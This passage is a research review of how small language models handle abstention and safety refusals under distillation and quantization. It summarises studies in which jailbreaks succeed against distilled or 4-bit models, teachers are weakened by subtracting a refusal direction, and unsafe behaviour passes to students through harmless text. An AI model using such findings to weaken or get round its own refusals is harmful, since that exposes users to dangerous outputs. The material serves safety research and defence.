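A model's behavior can reveal uncertainty that the model doesn't express. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option the second time. They counted any change of answer as an abstention.

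Without Second Guess, the models got about 40 of every 100 questions wrong. The method withheld about 20 of those wrong answers, but also about 9 right ones. Offering the "I don't know" option once cut wrong answers only from 40 to 38, because the models hardly ever chose it. Qwen3 4B was uncertain about some of its wrong answers on one test, but it changed 21 of them to another option and only 2 to "I don't know."

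The method helped weaker models most, which is encouraging for very small ones. It needs two runs per question and works only with multiple choice. It would also fail on a model that always picks the first option, because that model would usually give the same answer twice and so appear certain.

Moon tested whether models can follow the scoring rule when the prompt states it. On 500 factual questions with the threshold t set to 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than 1 percentage point. For SmolLM3 3B, the smallest model, it rose from 92% to 94%.

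The models responded to the wording rather than the number. Even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, the threshold barely affected their choice. Some 14-billion-parameter models did better on this part of the test, and in three families the larger model responded more to the threshold. The ability to compare a probability with a threshold may therefore improve with size.

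The app can do that comparison instead. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and used a program to show or withhold the answer based on the corrected estimate. The table compares this method with the prompt that offered "I abstain".

| Threshold | Prompt: questions answered | Prompt: accuracy | Program: questions answered | Program: accuracy |
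|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program gave far more answers, and most were right. Its advantage at the higher thresholds was small or uncertain. The correction also has to suit the questions that users ask. When Moon fitted the correction on one trivia collection and applied it to another with more obscure questions, the program scored worse at 0.75 than if it had declined every question. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B, 100 questions with known answers were too few for a useful correction at that threshold, but 200 were enough for a small gain.

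### What training for abstention achieves

Kadavath and colleagues tested what a model knew by asking it each trivia question 30 times and recording how often it was right. They then trained the model, with a small added output, to predict this rate before answering. The 52-billion-parameter model learned to separate trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 86%. On story completion, a task it hadn't been trained on, its AUROC was 61%. Training on several kinds of task raised that to 85%. Smaller models generalized less well to new tasks, so a very small model may need examples from every kind of question it will face.

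Moon had mixed results training a model directly to decide when to answer. OLMo 3 7B was trained on 2,276 trivia questions to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold in the prompt, which was 0.5 or 0.9. After training, it answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. But at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, it answered only 17%, when it should have answered more than at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds.

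The new habit was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." Further checks suggested that the model had learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer. That might be good enough for a very small model, which will fail on nearly all the hard ones. The training did not reduce the model's knowledge in these tests. Qwen2.5-7B responded better to the same training and did better at 0.75 than it would have by declining every question, so one model's failure doesn't show that the method can't work.

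Liquid AI has reported the largest improvement in abstention for a model meant for devices. LFM2.5-8B-A1B stores 8.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for each token. According to *Models / Liquid AI*, a page by Together AI, which hosts the model, training included reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for abstaining on questions beyond its reliable knowledge. The reward used the model's average success over several attempts, so the target depended on what this model could do. The Daily Pac's *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026) reports that, among questions the model didn't answer correctly, the share on which it avoided giving a wrong answer rose from 7% in the previous version to 63%.

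The two versions have about the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the change. Liquid AI also increased the pretraining text from 12 to 38 trillion tokens, but more text should mainly add knowledge. The reward more likely caused such a large change in how the model handles questions it can't answer.

### How reliable phone-sized models are

The figures for that model come from AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and science. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. The test's main index runs from −100 to 100 and is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

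index = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

This is the scoring rule with t = 0.5. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), for example, Qwen3.5-4B had an accuracy of 12.8% and a hallucination rate of 80%, which gives a score of −57.

The scores in the next table come from Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* announcement, except the score for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which is from Together AI, and the score for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which is from *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*. Parameter counts include lookup tables.

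| Model | Parameters | AA-Omniscience index |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8.3 billion | −24.7 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | −29.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | −49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 billion | −50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 billion | −54.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | −74.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 1.2 billion | −83 |

Every one of these models scored below 0, which is what a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question. Gemma 4 E2B, the basis for the fast version of the next Gemini Nano, must have given wrong answers to at least 74% of the questions. The questions are difficult, harder than the ones people ask their phones, but the models mostly tried to answer them.

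The models don't rank by size. The 2.6-billion-parameter model beat one with 9.7 billion, even though larger models usually know more. Liquid AI says it trained a specialist version of the model on knowledge and hallucination control, then used it as one of several teachers for the final model. However, Liquid AI's own 1.2-billion-parameter model did worst, and without a matched comparison we can't tell how much of that is due to its size.

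Builds compressed to 4 bits or fewer show the same contrast in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (August 2026). When LFM2.5-2.6B failed to give a correct answer, it avoided a wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 33% for Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model of similar size, and 24% and 1% for two settings of Qwen3.5-9B. The highest accuracy of any model on the iPhone was only 15%.

The two sets of results for LFM2.5-2.6B are inconsistent. Liquid AI reported an index of −29.5, but a hallucination rate of 21% can't produce an index below −21. Different builds and settings may explain the discrepancy. Differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

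There is even less evidence for very small models. LFM2.5-230M averaged 27 over the five tests in the phone benchmark, but that average includes following instructions and calling tools, so we can't tell from it how often the model admits ignorance. As with refusal, garbled replies from a model this small could be mistaken for restraint.

Trivia may not be the most useful test for these models, since developers use them mainly to sort text and extract details. The more relevant failure is inventing a detail, such as a date that isn't in the message. Şenol and colleagues found little relationship between how models handled values missing from a document and how they handled unknown facts. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth of 14 models on questions about invented people and things but first on the document test. A developer would need to test and train these two kinds of honesty separately.

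### Why the order of training can matter

Refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance both mean not giving the answer, and training a model to do one can affect the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to do both. When they taught the models to admit ignorance first and refuse harmful requests second, the models learned both and kept their general ability. In the reverse order, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost substantial general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly.

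To see why, the researchers wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. The four prompts in a set might all ask for a phone number. One asks for the number of a person who doesn't exist, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Another asks for a real person's private number, so the model should refuse. The other two are close variants that the model can properly answer. The researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal, as Joad and colleagues had done, here by comparing each of the first two prompts with its answerable variant.

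The directions for safety refusal and for admitting ignorance were closely aligned, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected admissions of ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on admissions of ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the safety refusal signal contains more of a general tendency to decline, while the ignorance signal is more specific to missing knowledge.

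Son and colleagues suggest that safety training followed by abstention training can make a model answer less often in general. In their account, safety training first makes the model more likely to decline any request, and the "I don't know" examples then strengthen this tendency.

The safety data could also be responsible. It came from FalseReject, which includes many harmless requests that look harmful, together with helpful answers. Training on it last may have taught the models to answer again after abstention training had made them cautious. In that case, mixing helpful answers into the final stage would matter more than the order of the stages.

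The 213 sets also contain only prompts that all six versions of the models handled as intended, and the unknown items are mostly things that don't exist. It may be easier for a model to detect that a person is invented than to detect that it can't recall facts about a real village doctor.

It is an open question whether the training order matters below 1 billion parameters. A smaller network has less capacity to separate the two kinds of refusal, so the interference could be worse. A developer could test this with little compute by training three copies of a 270-million-parameter model on the same examples, one in each order and one on a mixture, and then comparing how many ordinary questions each copy still answers correctly.

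## Whether a larger model can pass on its safety behavior

A developer who wants a very small model to refuse harmful requests and admit ignorance needs many good examples, which a larger model can write cheaply. But the small model lacks the capacity to learn all of the larger model's behavior through distillation, and the developer can only partly control what it fails to learn.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

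In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes replies to a set of prompts and the student trains on those replies, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer needs only the text, so the teacher can be a commercial model that runs on another company's servers.

The second method trains the student on the teacher's token probabilities. After the word "I" in a refusal, the teacher might give 70% to "can't", 20% to "won't" and tiny shares to thousands of other tokens. The student learns to reproduce the whole list, which contains more information than the one word the teacher wrote. The method requires access to the probabilities and, in its standard form, a teacher and student with the same vocabulary.

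With both methods, the student usually trains on text it did not write. In use, it will make mistakes that never appeared in that text. If it starts a reply to the tracking-app question with "Sure, first open", its training text may not include an example of getting from there back to a refusal. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the replies during training. The teacher computes its probabilities at each point in the student's text, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. This takes more computing because both models have to run throughout training.

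### When the student cannot match the teacher

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At a given point in a reply, let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to v as the next token and q(v) the probability that the student gives to it. The sum Σ runs over every token in the vocabulary. There are two versions:

forward KL = Σ p(v) × log[ p(v)/q(v) ]

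reverse KL = Σ q(v) × log[ q(v)/p(v) ]

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they penalize different mistakes. Forward KL is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher often writes, so minimizing it pushes the student to cover the full range of the teacher's replies. Reverse KL is large when the student often writes something the teacher rarely would, so the student can keep it low while leaving out some of the teacher's replies.

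The difference matters when the student has too little capacity. Suppose the teacher answers the tracking-app question with a plain refusal 60% of the time, a careful discussion 39% and instructions 1%. The student can write the refusal, but half of its attempts at a careful discussion turn into instructions. The table treats each kind of reply as if it were a single token.

| | Plain refusal | Careful discussion | Instructions | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
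|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that attempts both | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Student that sticks to refusing | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL favors the student that gives out instructions a quarter of the time, because that student at least covers the careful discussions, while reverse KL favors the student that refuses. *SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) uses reverse KL because it drives a model toward a single, explicit way of refusing.

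Training on the teacher's written replies amounts to minimizing forward KL, because the loss, averaged over many replies, differs from forward KL only by a constant that the student can't affect. On-policy distillation can use forward or reverse KL. Deniz and colleagues' formula for it applies forward KL to text the student writes.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a series of small reasoning models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models on text from its much larger DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 27.1% of direct requests (19 of 70), and the 7-billion-parameter model did so for 51.4% (36 of 70). The models began nearly all their written reasoning by restating the request as a problem to solve, with words such as "Okay, so I need to figure out".

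The larger student did worse, so a lack of capacity is a poor explanation. To check whether missing safety examples were to blame, Wang and colleagues tested two other students with 1.5 billion parameters, whose developers had included reasoning about safety in the training data. Averaged across the 12 attack types, attacks succeeded 6.7% and 1.6% of the time against these two models, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. These averages don't show how many harmless requests the two safer models refuse, and the models' training may have differed in other ways. Still, the results show that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can learn to behave much more safely than DeepSeek's student did.

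Even the weaker 1.5-billion-parameter student kept some resistance. It had the same rate on direct requests as Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had trained to refuse.

Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The score for "adversarial robustness" fell from 56.9 to 2.6, but this score measures accuracy on language tasks with altered wording, such as judging whether a review is positive, rather than refusal. Guessing would score far more than 2.6, so the distilled model probably failed to give its answers in the required form. Its refusal scores fell much less.

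| Score (higher is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on altered language tasks | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Safe replies to harmful prompts | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 90.3 | 89.2 |

A 23-point drop in safe replies is still serious. The model didn't answer more harmless requests in exchange, so d, which measures how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, fell from about 3.1 to 1.9.

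Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of an on-policy stage. They argue that a student that only imitates the teacher's text becomes overconfident in exact wordings, and small changes to the input then cause it to fail. On 50 altered prompts, they found that the distilled model's internal activity had a similarity of only 0.09 to the original model's, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.83 for a version distilled by a different method, which they say includes on-policy correction. However, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.6 on the altered tasks and 88.8 for safe replies, so this kind of distillation doesn't always do such damage. The models in this comparison have at least 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about very small ones.

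### Safe replies that made students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training student models on a safe teacher's refusals made them less safe, although this should have fixed the problem if missing safety examples were the cause. They trained three students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The students had only the text of the replies because OpenAI doesn't reveal that model's token probabilities.

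The researchers tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, and GPT-4o labeled each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. The teacher's attack success rate on this test was 3.1%. The table shows the students' rates in percent.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
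| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |

The increase for Llama could be chance, but the other two increases persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Models with 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points, so small size isn't the only cause.

A judge model classified 57% of the teacher's replies as simple refusals and about a third as "boundary" replies, such as those that discussed controversial history, explained which of several options was safe, or went along with a role-play while avoiding anything dangerous. As the last column shows, training on the simple refusals alone made Qwen and Llama safer than they were at the start. Gemma improved too, but its rate was still more than twice what it had been before training.

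This resembles the worked example above, in which a student tries to copy careful discussions and ends up giving instructions. Zhang and colleagues also suggest, with less evidence, that the students magnified the teacher's occasional failures and forgot some of their earlier safety training. Removing the boundary replies also made the training set smaller, so a fair comparison would remove the same number of replies at random.

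The training also lowered accuracy on grade-school math by 4 to 9 percentage points in every student, whether the student trained on all the replies or only on the simple ones.

One of the failures occurred because the model became more fluent. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave invalid replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts. After training, invalid replies in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which was in the training data, fell by about 10 percentage points, and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. A very small model, which produces more garbled text, could become more dangerous in the same way as it learns to write better.

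These results seem to conflict with Kim and Kim's finding that training on reasons works better than training on stock refusals. But the replies in their study all declined the request, while the boundary replies often answered part of it.

### Harmless training data and the chat format

Distillation can make a student model refuse fewer harmful requests even when none of the training data is about safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters from larger models in the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the training loss came from the written answers in the data and half from the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and student's output distributions.

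Chat models normally receive each message wrapped in a template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Each student had two versions, one trained with these markers and the other on the same text without them. The table gives attack success rates in percent on SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, with the markers in place.

| Student | Before distillation | Distilled without markers | Distilled with markers |
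|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

The students trained with markers also followed harmless instructions better, so the safer format costs some of the benefit of distillation.

To look for the cause, Budathoki and colleagues computed a refusal direction inside each model, as Joad and colleagues had done. After distillation without markers, this direction was almost unchanged (its similarity to the original was 0.97 to 0.99). With markers, the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, and in Gemma the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction shrank by half. They suspect that refusal is closely tied to the markers, and that thousands of helpful answers in the same format weaken the connection.

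Leaving out the markers during training may mostly hide the loss of safety rather than prevent it. When the researchers tested the students without markers, those trained without them had also become much less safe. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench had risen from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0%, Llama's from 35.2% to 50.6% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own device can easily leave the markers out.

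Budathoki and colleagues also conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their figures suggest that the combination matters most. When only Gemma's student model saw the markers, its rate was 18.3%, and when only the teacher saw them, it was 16.9%. The rate rose to 51.4% when both saw them, which is the usual way to distill a chat model. The effects were similar with reverse KL, so changing the objective does not remove the problem.

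### Traits that pass through harmless text

A developer might also unknowingly choose a teacher whose own safety training is damaged. Filtering out harmful replies may not stop the damage from spreading, because a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text that has no apparent connection to them. Cloud and colleagues showed this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's loss of safety passes to a student trained on its answers. They weakened two 7-billion-parameter teachers by subtracting a refusal direction from their internal activations, at several strengths. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and an unaltered copy of the original model was trained on those answers. A control student was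 trained on answers from the unweakened teacher.

The transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's loss of safety that appears in the student:

transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

The attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts rose from 4% to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B's most weakened teacher. Its student had a rate of 60%, compared with 6% for the control. The ratio of the student's increase over the control to the teacher's increase is therefore 54/88, or 0.61.

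| Strength of weakening | Llama 2: teacher | Llama 2: student | Qwen2.5: teacher | Qwen2.5: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Llama 2's student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, then inherited 25% to 32% of that loss. Qwen's student became steadily less safe. At the highest strength, 19% of Llama's replies on the safety test were garbled, so the result at a strength of 0.20 is more reliable. The researchers did not try subtracting random directions, which would show whether the damage comes specifically from weakened refusal or from any disturbance to the teacher.

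The control students' low rates show that training on a healthy teacher's harmless answers hardly affected safety, at least with up to 1,000 examples and a teacher identical to the student.

That last condition limits what the study implies for very small models, because a 270-million-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher cannot start with the same weights, as the study's teacher and student did. König and colleagues note that the effect may fail between models that are built differently, and they did not test models of different sizes within a family. Their experiment is closer to fine-tuning a very small model on text from another copy of itself than to distilling from a large model.

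### EASE: reasoning only about suspicious requests

The safer models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason about safety before they answer. On a phone, this reasoning takes time and battery power, especially if the model also does it for harmless requests, such as one for a recipe. Shi and colleagues developed EASE to teach small models this reasoning and limit it to suspicious requests.

Shi and colleagues first looked for the best teacher. They had several candidate models write out their reasoning about 10,000 harmful requests, trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the results, and tested the copies on 250 new jailbreaks. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones. The researchers think the largest models' reasoning was too complex for the student to learn. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak.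 It sometimes wrote harmful replies, and its student did badly even after a filter removed them.

The chosen teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. What appears to be the same model scored only 83.0 for safe replies in tests by Deniz and colleagues, lower than most models without this kind of distillation. It could still teach safety because it received a written policy for each type of harm along with the request, and because a guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, removed any harmful replies. The student saw only the request, the reasoning and the final reply, so it had to learn the policy from examples.

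After this first phase, the student reasoned about nearly everything. For the second phase, the researchers gave the original model 10,000 jailbreaks and found which ones worked. The student then trained on three kinds of example:

- 1,500 of the successful jailbreaks, with reasoning followed by a refusal
- 1,000 plainly harmful requests, with an immediate refusal
- 1,750 ordinary tasks, with an immediate answer

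The next table shows attack success rates in percent on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. It compares EASE with training on refusals alone and with a method that makes the model reason every time.

| Model | Original | Refusals only | Always reasons | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.8 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |

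The models trained with EASE reasoned through 78% to 81% of these requests, at most 4.5% of plainly harmful ones and none of the ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday common sense, Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies averaged 31 tokens, compared with 29 for the original model and 317 when it always reasoned. At 20 tokens a second, a 31-token reply takes less than 2 seconds and a 317-token reply takes about 16. Scores for knowledge, common sense and math fell by no more than 1.2 points.

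WildJailbreak gives EASE an advantage, because the jailbreaks in EASE's second phase came from the same collection. On a separate set of 1,405 jailbreaks from online forums and similar sources, EASE was slightly better than constant reasoning in two models and slightly worse in the third. Llama Guard 3 8B both filtered the training data and judged the results, so the students may have learned to meet its criteria specifically. The big improvement over training on refusals alone is more convincing, because it also appears on the separate set.

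### SafeSteer: a model as its own teacher

Li and colleagues avoid the gap between teacher and student by using the same model for both. The teacher is a copy of the model with an added refusal direction, which makes it refuse every request, including harmless ones.

A student that fully imitated such a teacher would be useless, so the researchers limit what it can learn. They compare the teacher's token probabilities with the original model's and select the 50 tokens whose probability the refusal direction most consistently raises. The student writes eight replies to each of 100 harmful requests, and training reduces the reverse KL on only those 50 tokens. Because all the requests are harmful, the training never includes refusals of harmless ones.

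Average attack success over seven tests fell from 2.9% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B and from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. The improvement was smaller in Llama 3.2 3B (5.3% to 4.1%) and negligible in Llama 3 8B (3.8% to 3.5%). Average scores for general ability changed by less than 1 point in all four models. The models also still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before, so they had not become like their teacher in this respect.

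All four models already refused most harmful requests, and SafeSteer relies on that. The teacher can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so any ability to do so in the finished model comes from its earlier training and from the researchers' choice of requests. SafeSteer needs little data and no larger model, so it could be a practical remedy for a very small model that recognizes harmful requests but often fails to refuse them. It would probably help less if the model can't recognize them.

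### Whether students copy the form or the judgment

Zhang and colleagues argue that their student models imitated the surface of the teacher's refusals without learning the principles behind them. The evidence fits this claim but is indirect. Simple refusals carried over better than subtle replies, as would be expected if the students were copying wording. The researchers also cite the drop in math scores, but forgetting math doesn't show that the students failed to learn the principles behind the refusals.

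EASE offers the best evidence that student models learn more than stock phrasing, because its students chose when to reason and did so almost only for disguised requests. They may still have learned to recognize the disguise rather than the harm. Putting harmless questions in the same disguises would help test this, for example by framing a request for a bread recipe as a scene in a crime novel. A student that had learned only to spot jailbreaks would refuse to give the recipe.

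The smallest students in these experiments have 1.5 billion parameters, so any conclusion about very small models is an inference. Liquid AI's 230-million-parameter model shows that distillation is practical at that size, but the company hasn't said whether the teacher's refusals carried over. If the pattern Shi and colleagues found holds for smaller students, a 270-million-parameter student may need a simpler teacher than a 1.5-billion-parameter one does. Yet their 7-billion-parameter teacher was already too weak to reason reliably about safety. A developer could try to get around this by having a capable teacher write short, simple explanations, or by distilling in steps through a model of intermediate size.

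Plain refusals require the least capability from the student, so they are the safer choice until someone tests those options. But they would also teach it the least about which requests it should not refuse, so the developer would need to add matched harmless examples like those of Xue and colleagues.

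## What quantization does to refusal

Researchers usually test a model's safety at 16 bits per weight, but the copy on a phone often has about 4. Some 4-bit builds refuse far less often than their originals, while others refuse more often or hardly change. The capacity view suggests that refusal depends on fine distinctions that are lost at low precision, which would explain only the builds that refuse less.

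### Rounding to 16 levels

Four bits can represent 16 different values, so a 4-bit build replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 levels. The levels are usually evenly spaced, and each small group of weights, often 64, has its own set. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rule as

rounded weight = s × round( (w − z) / s ) + z

where w is the original weight, s is the distance between levels and z is an offset that sets where the levels lie. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.12 to 0.18. The 16 levels have 15 steps between them, so s is 0.30/15 = 0.02. With z at −0.12, a weight of 0.053 lies 8.65 steps above the bottom, which rounds to 9 steps and gives 0.06. The error is 0.007, and no weight in the group can be off by more than half a step, or 0.01. One unusually large weight would widen the steps for all 64. At 8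 bits there are 255 steps, so the errors are about 17 times smaller.

The file also has to hold s and z for every group. With 16 bits for each of them, a group of 64 weights takes

64 × 4 + 16 + 16 = 288 bits

or 4.5 bits per weight. In this format Gemma 3 270M takes about 152 MB, compared with 135 MB at exactly 4 bits. Groups of 32 fit the weights more closely but take 5 bits per weight.

### How the formats differ

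The simplest method rounds every weight to its nearest level. Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) runs sample text through the model to find which inputs to each layer matter most, then rescales the weights so that rounding does less damage there. GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. All three methods can produce files with 4.5 bits per weight, but the rounded values will differ.

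GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal devices. It is not itself a rounding method, and it can hold weights at many precisions. The number in a build's name gives the approximate number of bits per weight, so Q8_0 has about 8 and Q2_K about 2. Q4_K_M stores most weights at 4 bits and some of the more sensitive ones at 6.

These methods try to keep a layer's weights or its output close to the original. None of them treats refusal as a separate goal.

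### Builds that kept their quality but refused less

Quantization can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without making its writing worse, so developers who assume that a compressed model is safe because it still writes well, as they often do, can be wrong. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, quality stayed about the same or rose while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare a reply's meaning with that of a reference text.

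| Model | Build | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −62 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −21 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −14 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12 |
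| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11 |

The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds but no GGUF build with 4 or more bits. When a judge model scored the replies, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points in all six models.

Some of the largest losses are partly due to the scoring method. The refusal figures in the table appear to come from matching text patterns, a form of keyword matching. When the judge scored the replies, no GPTQ build changed by more than 51 points, so at least 17 of the 68 points that Llama 3.2 1B lost depend on the scoring method. A 51-point loss would still be severe. Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, and all ten builds stayed on the list.

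### Why quality may have risen

The 8-point rise in quality is suspicious. Rounding discards information, so it might not harm a model's writing, but it should not improve it that much. Kadadekar does not explain the rise.

A difference in software could explain both the better quality and the lost refusals. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. The baselines appear to be GGUF copies too, since 40 of the 51 combinations are GGUF and the other 11 are AWQ or GPTQ. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ builds differ from their baselines in software as well as rounding. Two of the six models also seem to have had 8-bit baselines, because Kadadekar used the highest available precision when there was no 16-bit copy.

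Programs can differ in how they wrap a prompt in the chat template or when they cut off a reply. Budathoki and colleagues found that leaving out the template's markers raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.2 3B by 8.5 points with no change to the weights. That is far less than 68 points, so a missing template may not fully explain the loss. But the largest losses all occurred where the software appears to have changed too. By the judge's scores, no GGUF build changed by more than 17 points, even at 2 bits. Running the 16-bit originals in all three programs would show whether the software contributed to the losses.

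### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B more carefully. Kaya made every build from the same 16-bit weights as its original and ran most of them in one program, Apple's MLX. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, and Kaya compared each with a 16-bit copy run in the same program.

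Each model took two kinds of test. In the forced start, it received a harmful request and the beginning of a reply that complied, and had to continue that reply. In the free start, it received a jailbreak and wrote the whole reply itself. A judge model then decided whether each reply did what the user had asked.

Kaya also made an 8-bit build of each model as a control. These builds assigned almost the same probabilities to text as the originals, but most of their forced-start replies were worded differently. The judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of the requests. About as many replies became harmful as stopped being harmful, so the rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. A few replies that turn harmful after quantization therefore prove little, and testers need to count changes in both directions.

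For the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge's label changed on 101 of 562 requests. Of these, 68 replies became harmful and 33 became harmless, a net shift of

(68 − 33) / 562 = 6.2 points

The table shows the shifts for all three models. A positive number means the 4-bit build complied more often, and an asterisk marks the two shifts that passed Kaya's main statistical tests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
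|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start (562 requests) | +6.2* | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start (400 jailbreaks) | −2.3 | −10.3* | +3.8 |

Quantization made one model easier to push into a harmful reply but made another, Llama 3.2 3B, less likely to comply with a jailbreak. Llama complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits.

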